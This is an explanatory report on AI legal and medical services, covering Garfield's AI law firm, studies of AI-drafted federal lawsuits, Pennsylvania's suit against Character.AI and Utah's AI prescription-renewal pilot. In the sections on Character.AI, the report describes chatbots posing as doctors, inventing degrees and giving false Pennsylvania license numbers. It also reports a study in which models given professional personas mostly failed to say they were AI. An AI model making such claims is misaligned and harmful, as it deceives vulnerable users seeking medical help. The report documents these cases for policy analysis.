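Garfield's strongest safeguard, a solicitor's check of every document, is also the hardest to keep up as the firm grows. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reported that Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded Garfield, was at first checking every document himself. He planned to hire more solicitors if there were too many for him to check. But £7.50 pays for only two minutes of checking at £225 an hour, the rate another firm charged for a trainee's work. At launch, Young had planned to move eventually to checking samples chosen according to risk. That would be cheaper, but some clients would then be relying on documents that no lawyer had read.

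### How Garfield has fared

A television documentary compared Garfield with a trainee solicitor on a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which documents were whose, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and said a judge would have had to ask quite a few questions about Garfield's. The builder would still choose the AI, which is reasonable when a lawyer costs nearly a quarter of the debt, even if the lawyer's work is better. One claim isn't enough to tell how often the missing information would matter.

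Garfield won its first trial in June 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The client, a freelancer, recovered £7,000 from a hospitality business and defeated a counterclaim. Garfield drafted the documents, and the firm hired a junior barrister to argue the case at a three-hour hearing. The barrister called the documents "more than sufficient" for that trial, and the client reportedly paid about £400 in fees, according to Legal Cheek.

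By then, users had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000, or about £800 per claim. These are the firm's own figures, and they don't show how many claims failed or how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary reminder. Young has said that 70 to 80 percent of disputes end after a letter before action, and that many other law firms find the same. The service may help mostly by making it cheap to send a letter.

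The High Court's ruling in *Mazur* briefly raised doubts about this arrangement by holding that staff who aren't authorized to conduct litigation may only support someone who is. Young replied that Garfield's software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation; the licensed solicitor supervising it does, and would therefore be responsible for the case. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ChatGPT in Chicago, but its argument would make the user responsible.

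The Court of Appeal overturned *Mazur* in 2026 and allowed unauthorized people to conduct litigation under supervision, according to Chambers' *A sigh of relief* (2026). The ruling helps firms that rely on supervision, but the case was about human staff. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI* reports that, before the appeal, the Law Society warned that nobody could be certain how a court would apply the rules to AI.

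The SRA has continued to approve such firms. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* mentions LawFairy, which the SRA says it authorized in the same way as any other law firm. Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation, opened in November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

### When the alternative is no help

The main argument for permitting such software is that most people with a civil legal problem never get a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. Small businesses have the same difficulty when they try to recover small debts. Young got the idea of helping with debts from his brother-in-law, a plumber, who usually wrote off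 unpaid bills because going to court cost too much. For people like these, the realistic alternative to an AI assistant is often to do nothing, so it makes little sense to compare the assistant with a good lawyer.

How much an imperfect assistant helps depends on what would happen if the person did nothing. A tenant who ignores an eviction suit usually loses automatically, so even a clumsy answer may be an improvement. But an assistant that drafts whatever people ask for harms someone with a hopeless claim, who would be better off not filing. Filing wastes the fee and months of their time, and leaves the other side with a legal bill.

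People without a lawyer rarely have no help at all, since they can search the web, use a court's self-help center or ask a friend. In the Oxford trial, people with a search engine did at least as well as those with a chatbot. Even some who want wider access say there is little evidence that legal technology helps people. Georgetown Law's response to Shah and Levy, which defends people who use AI to go to court, begins by recalling an earlier argument that such evidence is scarce.

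Cheap legal help can also make life harder for people without lawyers, because they may have to defend themselves against the claims it produces. Garfield's customers are creditors. Young says law firms have noticed they could use it to pursue more small debts without hiring staff, although he also argues that debtors benefit from receiving properly prepared claims. In the United States, a handful of companies already file most predatory debt suits, according to Georgetown Law, and they often win because the debtor never responds. If AI makes those suits cheaper to file, access to justice will improve only if debtors get help too.

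### More people in federal court without a lawyer

The largest body of evidence on what people do with AI legal help comes from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analyzed more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. They also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record events such as motions, replies and orders.

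The table compares self-represented cases before and after the release of ChatGPT. The docket figures cover the first 180 days of each case, and the outcome figures cover cases that ended within 180 days.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Docket entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
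| Docket entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (mid-2025) |
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, so there is no sign that many clients abandoned their lawyers. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who filed almost twice as many cases without a lawyer in 2025 as in an average year from 2015 to 2022. The number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

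The courts' workload grew faster than the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more docket entries per court than before ChatGPT was released. Courts still finished about the same share of cases within 180 days, despite the extra paperwork. Lawyers' cases also generated more entries, so self-represented people aren't responsible for all of the extra work.

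Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes barely changed. Georgetown Law sees a hint of improvement, because losses fell by 6 points and settlements rose by 3. But a dismissal usually means that the plaintiff lost, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79 to 76 percent. Defendants' share of self-represented cases also fell, from about 19 percent to 9 percent, which complicates the comparison because a dismissal is good for a defendant. The safest reading is that more people did about as badly as before.

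### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving no courts without it to serve as a comparison. They base their argument on when and where the share of self-represented cases rose. It had stayed near 11 percent for two decades, then rose in almost every state. It rose most in types of case where the main task is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly changed in patent and securities cases, which require expertise for much longer.

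The researchers also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1 of the 800 from before 2023, then 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that nobody had validated the detector on legal text and that such tools often misjudge text by people writing in a second language. The single false alarm among the 800 earlier complaints answers much of the first objection but less of the second, because lawyers wrote many of the complaints in the sample. For the same reason, the 18 percent figure doesn't show how many self-represented people used AI.

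The number of self-represented defendants fell, which counts against economic hardship as a rival explanation for the rise in self-represented filings. Hardship should have increased that number, because people in debt get sued and can't afford lawyers. Filings also rose less during earlier economic trouble. Georgetown Law finds a 42 percent rise in self-represented filings from 2008 to 2012 in Shah and Levy's data, while MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites a rise of nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013, based on figures from the federal courts' administrative office. The 2025 count is almost 80 percent above the long-run average.

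Georgetown Law also suggests that people brought their own lawsuits after the Trump administration cut back consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025. That may have contributed to the jump that year, but the share had already reached 14.5 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. AI is the most likely main cause of the increase, with politics and the economy adding to it.

### Better-looking complaints, more dismissals

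Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same increase and then asked how AI-written complaints fare. The study covered 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants about civil rights and other federal statutes. It flagged those with three features typical of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release.

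The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and the flagged cases more often ended before the defendant had answered. Flagged plaintiffs also won slightly less often, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't prove that AI made anyone's complaint worse. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, compared with 70 percent of the others, and some of them might not have been able to file without help. If AI lets people bring weaker claims, complaints drafted with it will fail more often even if it improves every one of them. A court could separate the two effects by offering a drafting assistant to a random half of the people who come to its self-help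 center with a dispute. It would then have to follow everyone, including those who decide not to sue.

The people filing also don't closely fit the access argument. Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. The number with waivers still grew by roughly 30 percent because total filings rose so much, but people who could pay the fee account for most of the increase in filings. Those people may still be unable to afford a lawyer.

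Cohen-Sasson points out that a constant success rate still means more successes when more people file. Shah and Levy's counts fit this: settlements in quickly resolved cases rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Quick dismissals rose by about 1,300 a quarter over the same period. Whether the additional settlements justify the additional dismissals depends on what the settlements were worth and what the dismissed cases cost everyone involved, which neither study measured.

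### Permitting AI legal help under conditions

American proposals for permitting AI legal help differ mainly in who would check the software and when. Texas's rule requires no check. Kahana would have an outside body certify a system before its release, while the Berkeley and Swarthmore researchers would let bars and courts set the standards.

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators collect evidence before changing the rules for everyone. Utah opened one for legal services in 2020. Its supreme court lets approved companies offer services that would otherwise break the rules, and requires them to report data on complaints. Utah has also waived medical rules for an AI prescribing pilot. According to the International Bar Association, some Canadian provinces have legal sandboxes too.

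To allow a company like Garfield, most American states would also have to change their rules on who can own a law firm. Garfield has outside investors, and one of its founders is a physicist, but these states let only lawyers own any part of a law firm, to keep investors from influencing legal advice. Arizona dropped that rule in 2021. Where the rule remains, a company like Garfield would have to be owned entirely by lawyers or sell its software to a firm that is.

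OpenAI could meet some of Garfield's conditions for a general-purpose assistant, such as buying insurance and naming someone to answer for legal advice. It could not have a lawyer read every reply, and a ban on mentioning case law would make the assistant much less useful for research, so regulators would have to rely more on testing. The FTC's order offers a starting point. It requires DoNotPay to have evidence before comparing its software to a lawyer, and a regulator would want roughly the same evidence before letting software do a lawyer's work. Accuracy on exam questions wouldn't be enough. The tests would need to involve people with real disputes, including some who should be told they have no case.

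Even good software could overload the courts if it brought in many more valid claims. Congress sets the number of federal judges, and Shah and Levy say current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. They suggest relaxing that restriction, sending simple cases to magistrate judges or specialized procedures, or even creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. Such a court would raise the problem Hartzog and Silbey identified with automated decisions, since a person whose case the AI rejected would need to know why and be able to appeal to a human judge.

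## Pennsylvania's medical board against Character.AI

The Federal Trade Commission could act against DoNotPay because the company advertised its software as a lawyer. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor. The company runs Character.AI, a site where users create characters and chat with those made by others. The site has more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters. PPC Land describes the suit as the first known case in which a state medical licensing authority has used its licensing law against an AI platform.

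The board is part of Pennsylvania's Department of State, which set up a task force of 12 employees in February to look for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. The department also opened a complaint line, which had received 18 complaints by May, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026). The department would not say who had complained about Character.AI.

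### The conversation with "Emilie"

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes one conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, created a character to chat as, and searched the site for "psychiatry." The search returned a large number of results, and he chose "Emilie," whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

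He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. It replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

The chatbot also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration as a psychiatrist in the United Kingdom. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a license there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia," and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

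The complaint quotes no diagnosis or prescription. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), Emilie claimed to be authorized to prescribe medication, but in the reply quoted in the complaint, Emilie claimed only to be authorized to carry out an assessment.

By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That figure doesn't show how many people used the chatbot, how many of them wanted medical help, or how many were acting out a story.

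### What the Medical Practice Act forbids

Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, only a medical doctor may practice medicine, purport to practice it, use a title such as "physician" to appear authorized, or present themselves as authorized in any other way. FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery* reproduces this list.

The Act calls all four "unauthorized practice," so the board can win without proving that Emilie treated anyone. The board relies mainly on the title and the claimed license. It argues in its complaint that using the title of psychiatrist to appear authorized is unauthorized practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Another section of the Act forbids attempting to offer to practice without a license, which might cover the offer of an assessment.

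Under the Act's express terms, the board doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. This helps the board a great deal, since the only patient in the complaint is an investigator who was testing the site. It also makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm, because otherwise the board could not stop an impostor until a patient had suffered. But the case offers patients no compensation. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the board isn't asking for money.

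The board has asked the court to order Character Technologies to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine" (*'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist*, National Law Review, 2026). Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

Under *63 Pa. Stat. § 422.38* (1985), if the court finds a violation, it must forbid the conduct until the defendant has a license. Unlike a human impostor, who could in principle go to medical school and qualify, a software company can't get a license, so an order against Character Technologies would in practice be permanent.

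The requested order largely repeats the statute and doesn't specify what the company would have to change. The company could delete Emilie, remove every character described as a doctor, or keep the characters but stop them from claiming real licenses, which is the only option that would still let users write a hospital drama.

### The company's defenses

Character Technologies declined to discuss the lawsuit, but its statements to reporters outline a defense. It told Bloomberg Law that users create the characters, that they are fictional, and that every chat carries a disclaimer warning users not to rely on the characters for professional advice. According to *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026), the disclaimers also say that everything a character says "should be treated as fiction."

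The argument about fiction is the most serious. An actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't practicing medicine, and the investigator had also entered the conversation as a character. But viewers can't describe their symptoms to a television surgeon and get an offer to assess them. The investigator also asked whether Emilie was licensed in his state, as a user might if they were unsure whether the doctor was real. Such a user would most need the truth at that point, but the chatbot answered in character.

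The company's second argument is that users make the characters, which leaves open who is responsible for what the characters say. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, asks whether the company designed its system in a way that foreseeably allowed such statements, or whether one user's character invented a believable past. The description of Emilie quoted in the complaint contains no license number. The company's model supplied one during the conversation, so the user who wrote the description is at most partly responsible.

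Invented credentials are also a foreseeable result of telling a model that it is a doctor. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen models with publicly available weights by asking them where their expertise came from. The models acknowledged being AI in 99.8 percent of answers when they had no assigned role, but in only 24 percent when told that they were a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. In that role, some described medical school and surgical training as the source of their knowledge.

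Diep then tested whether a company could fix this without removing the role. Telling the "neurosurgeon" to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised the share of answers that acknowledged AI from 22.7 to 66.6 percent. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2 percent. Diep didn't test Character.AI's own model or ask directly about a license. Still, the result suggests that a site can keep its fictional doctors and make them much more honest about being AI, though one added sentence isn't enough, since a third of answers still didn't acknowledge it.

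The company's third argument is that it provides disclaimers. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubts that such warnings get through to users. A Character.AI user receives two contradictory messages: a standing notice that the character isn't real and a specific reply that it has a Pennsylvania license. The law firm Cooley warns that disclaimers can even hurt a company, because they may show that it knew about the law.

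Character Technologies might also argue that the First Amendment protects its characters' words. It made that argument in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the site, died by suicide. The company compared her suit to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech" (quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*).

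That ruling gives Pennsylvania limited help. A trial court issued it at an early stage, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. The board may have a stronger argument under *Chiles v. Salazar*, where the Supreme Court distinguished laws about professionals' qualifications from laws about their opinions. A rule against falsely claiming a license concerns qualifications and applies whatever the speaker thinks about depression. The company would reply that a fictional character's claim isn't a false statement of fact, which returns to its first argument.

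No ruling in the Pennsylvania case had been reported by early December.

### Claiming a license and doing a doctor's work

Pretending to have a license and doing work that requires one are two separate wrongs, and the complaint combines them. Suppose two chatbots receive the investigator's message about feeling sad, empty and tired. The first says it is a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania, gives a license number, and asks how his week has been. The second says it is an AI and not a doctor, then tells him he probably has moderate depression and names an antidepressant to ask for.

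| | "I'm a licensed psychiatrist" | "I'm not a doctor, but you have depression" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a license | Yes | No |
| Does a doctor's work | No | Arguably |
| Evidence the board needs | The conversation and a license search | The conversation, probably a medical expert, and a ruling on what counts as practice |

The board could quickly prove its case against the first chatbot, because the claim is in writing and the state keeps the list of license holders. Cooley considers the bar low for this reason. Presenting oneself as authorized may be enough, even without providing any care.

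A case against the second chatbot would be harder because the board would have to show that the answer was medicine. Pennsylvania defines medicine as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health. Read literally, that definition would cover a fitness magazine or a grandmother's advice about a cold, so a court would have to interpret it more narrowly. Like the judge in the Nippon Life case, the court would have to separate information from advice.

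But the second chatbot could do more harm. Its user might take the suggested drug, or put off seeing someone who would have noticed a thyroid problem. Stopping chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed protects people from trusting them on that basis, but it doesn't protect people from bad advice given without such a claim.

Most mainstream assistants resemble the second chatbot. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models from eight developers and collected 35,055 answers. The questions described 17 conditions, along with recent grief and everyday stress, from the viewpoint of a clinician, a relative or the person affected. One version, close to the investigator's message, describes someone who has felt depressed for four months, can't enjoy anything and is barely getting through work. Some questions were open requests for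 a recommendation, and others were about medication, therapy, medical procedures or apps.

The models recommended specific treatments, mostly ones they also rated well when the researchers had them score a list of options. Many gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion and gave patients and relatives simpler, more hedged advice. Recommending a treatment isn't the same as claiming a license, so a law about titles wouldn't cover this kind of advice. The researchers used the developers' interfaces without added instructions, so consumer apps may answer differently.

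The wording of the question also affected the quality of the suggestions. When Flathers and colleagues asked about one kind of treatment, models more often named options that they themselves rated as poor first choices, though usually with conditions. A patient may therefore get a worse suggestion by asking which drug to take than by asking what to do.

People who receive harmful advice from software that doesn't claim to have a license can still sue. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Unlike a patient who brings a private suit, the Pennsylvania board doesn't have to wait for an injury or connect the advice to the harm.

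The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could also act against chatbots under federal medical device law. Cooley points out that software intended to diagnose or treat a disease can count as a device whatever the company calls it, because the FDA also considers how people use a product and what output it gives them. A disclaimer that the software isn't a doctor wouldn't change that. So far, though, the FDA has mostly left enforcement against chatbots to the states.

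### Laws against chatbots that use professional titles

California has made the first wrong easier to prosecute. Its older title rules bar people without the right license from calling themselves doctors or nurses. Those rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). A company could argue that its software, not the company itself, had claimed to be a doctor.

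The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor signed that October, closes that gap. It lets licensing boards enforce the title rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a protected title in its advertising or operation. It also bars AI systems from implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a character as popular as Emilie could produce thousands of violations.

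The law would weaken two of Character Technologies' defenses. The company could no longer argue that the title rules weren't written for software, and because it develops and deploys the system, it would struggle to blame the user who typed the description. The fiction defense might survive, since a California court could still decide that a character in an obvious story doesn't "indicate or imply" that anyone holds a license.

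California's AB 489 doesn't regulate the health advice that AI gives, although it is in a new chapter of the state's code called "Health Advice From Artificial Intelligence." An assistant that clearly identifies itself as software can diagnose depression without violating the law. Oregon has an even narrower law, which has barred AI systems from using nursing titles since January 2026, according to National Law Review.

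Delaware tried to cover both wrongs with a 2026 law that, according to Cooley, bars AI systems from using the titles of doctors and nurses, receiving a license, or practicing medicine. The ban on practicing medicine would apply to a chatbot that says it isn't a doctor only if a court decides that its answer was medical practice. Other measures restrict the advice itself, including a New York bill on liability for chatbots and bans on AI therapy in seven states, listed in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

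### Five more sites with false licenses

In June 2026, about a month after the lawsuit, the news organization Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's test on other platforms. Its reporter, Jaxon White, selected or created a doctor character on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, described some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania license numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same conditions.

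On Talkie, a ready-made character called "Dr. Jenna," with more than 37,000 "connectors," suggested depression and asked about family history. It claimed to have practiced for five years and gave its license number as 12345. When asked if it was a doctor, Replika's chatbot at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a false license number only after White told it that it was a doctor.

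These failures are more serious when a stranger created the character. Replika and Nomi users have to create their own characters, so anyone who talks to a doctor there has usually invented it and should know that the license is made up. Someone who finds Dr. Jenna, as the investigator found Emilie, may not know this. A board with few investigators would do well to start with public characters.

Kindroid told White that its model invents a license number to suit the role, much as it would invent "a fictional case citation," and cannot check the medical board's registry. That explanation is probably accurate, but it is a weak excuse. None of Kindroid's characters has a license, so the company could block every claim to one without checking the registry.

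A chatbot can also give a license number that belongs to a real doctor. A local television station reported in a headline that a chatbot had given it one, and the Shapiro Administration included the report in a list of coverage. A patient who looked up that number would find a valid license and might be more inclined to believe the chatbot.

Even if the board wins, the order will bind only Character Technologies, not the other five companies whose chatbots White tested. If the order were limited to Emilie, it would cover one of 18 million characters on a site where any user can create another psychiatrist. The case may still influence other companies. Replika told White that it had "taken measures" to address the concerns raised in the lawsuit, though its chatbot could still be persuaded to claim a false license.

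The test is easy to repeat, however. One reporter did it with a short list of sites and the state's public license search. The task force could run the same questions through every popular site each month, publish the results and sue the companies that don't fix the problem. That would catch false license claims faster than waiting for complaints, since the state received only 18 in about three months.

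## AI prescribing in Utah and the medical board that was not consulted

When Pennsylvania's medical board went to court over a chatbot that presented itself as a doctor, Utah was already allowing an AI system to do part of a doctor's job. Software run by Doctronic, a health technology company, interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. State officials agreed not to enforce the licensing rules that would have blocked the service, and Utah's medical board learned about it after it had opened.

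### How Utah waived the rules

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily sets aside rules for one company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces a rule must also sign the agreement to set it aside. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement's initial term is up to 12 months, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

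The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the Doctronic pilot. Although the title calls it a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The program went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement's terms, the Division won't treat the software's renewals as unlawful practice. It also won't discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue for malpractice, but Utah gave up much of its power to discipline anyone over these renewals. The office now tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals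 are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement.

The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The original list had about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database, Surescripts, for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers conflict, fall outside medical guidelines or suggest a problem with the drug, the software sends the case to a Doctronic doctor licensed in Utah.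 Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

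Phase 1 covered only 250 patients, little more than one per drug, which was too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, because at that rate there is still a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The state later changed the rule to require 250 renewals for each group of medications before that group can move to phase 2.

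Phase 3 relies on a small sample. If the software made ten dangerous renewals in a month, a 5 percent sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 percent sample would have a 65 percent chance. Complaints and pharmacists would catch some of the rest, but a patient who slowly gets worse on an unsuitable drug may not complain.

### The board's letter and the state's reply

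On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members (eight doctors and three physician assistants) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Mark Steinagel, who heads the Division, and Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, refused the next day. The table compares the letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) with the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

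| The board's argument | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| The state told the board only after the system was live. | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state adopted many of their suggestions. It will involve the board more. |
| Every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment about dose, side effects and interactions. | The software has to make similar checks and pass complex cases to a doctor. |
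| Patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. | They must see a doctor at regular intervals, and the software can't handle new or controlled drugs. |
| Financial motives overrode patient safety. | The state has no interest in any company's financial success. |
| The state should suspend the pilot pending discussion. | A doctor still reviews every renewal, so the pilot already meets the standard of care. |

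State officials first responded to the board's complaint by saying that they had consulted doctors, but they did not explain why they had left out the board that licenses doctors. They could easily have asked the board, because it advises the same Division that signed the agreement in October. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that its members were in effect informed "no, you don't have a say in it" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

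The officials in turn objected to the board's procedure, writing in a footnote that it should have produced its letter through a public meeting, as Utah's open-meetings law intends. That is a reasonable expectation of a public body, though the state itself had waited more than two months to announce the signed agreement.

On clinical judgment, the board described how doctors ought to handle refills, but practice often falls short. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) that a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A patient who answers the software's questions may therefore get more attention than one whose doctor clicks "approve". The office admitted that there is little good national data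 on how carefully doctors review refills.

But the office also conceded much of the board's case. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the software has only a text conversation and a record of what pharmacies dispensed. It may lack laboratory results, hospital notes or new diagnoses. The office acknowledged that this missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot treats. For example, if a diabetic patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last refill, metformin may no longer be safe at the same dose, but the pharmacy record would not show the change.

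The office considered requiring access to health records but decided only to encourage it, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot might help. This is a good argument for offering them a free video visit, which the office also recommended.

Its other main reason, that the drug list already left out medicines requiring routine laboratory tests, is less convincing. Metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine were on the list, and the memorandum mentioned kidney and thyroid tests as results that could inform a renewal. It also proposed requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, another drug on the list.

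The state's strongest argument was against immediate suspension, because a doctor was still checking every renewal. But that argument does not answer the board's underlying objection, because the pilot is designed to end those checks. It would have been harder for the state to refuse a request to block phase 2. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to take that position and to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe.

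The officials reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity". Unlike Pennsylvania's board, which could take Character Technologies to court, Utah's could only recommend a suspension to the officials who had approved the pilot.

Even so, the state soon changed the pilot in response to clinical concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. The May memorandum recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at about 90 days. The state later confirmed that it had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills. Clinicians had reviewed the original list and missed or accepted these risks, which supports the board's claim that it had something to add.

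The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah had waived discipline and left lawsuits as patients' main protection, which these terms threatened. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals under the pilot.

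### What the results show so far

About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When doctors disagreed with the software, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in its analyses. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

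The first detailed results came out in June. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* gives them as percentages, which the table converts into outcomes per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctor's judgment | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Send to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
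| Send to a doctor | Thought it too cautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most for safety. In phase 1, a doctor can stop those renewals and ask for a laboratory result, but in phase 2 the patient may already have the drug by the time a doctor reviews the request. These 65 patients would not necessarily come to harm, because a doctor can want more information without having found the drug dangerous.

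The software's 91 percent agreement rate on renewals is also hard to judge without knowing how often two doctors agree, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. In slides for the board, the office reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). The office now expects companies in the sandbox to publish both rates (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*).

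Agreement still can't show that the software asked the right questions, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information it had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and the software didn't ask, the doctor and the software might both approve a blood thinner, and the case would count as agreement. Patients in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms. The American College of Physicians also argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and that researchers should look for significant problems the software misses.

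A better test would have a doctor independently interview a random sample of the patients, with their full health records, and then compare the doctor's decisions with the software's. It would cost more than reading the software's notes, but Utah could limit it to the riskier drugs.

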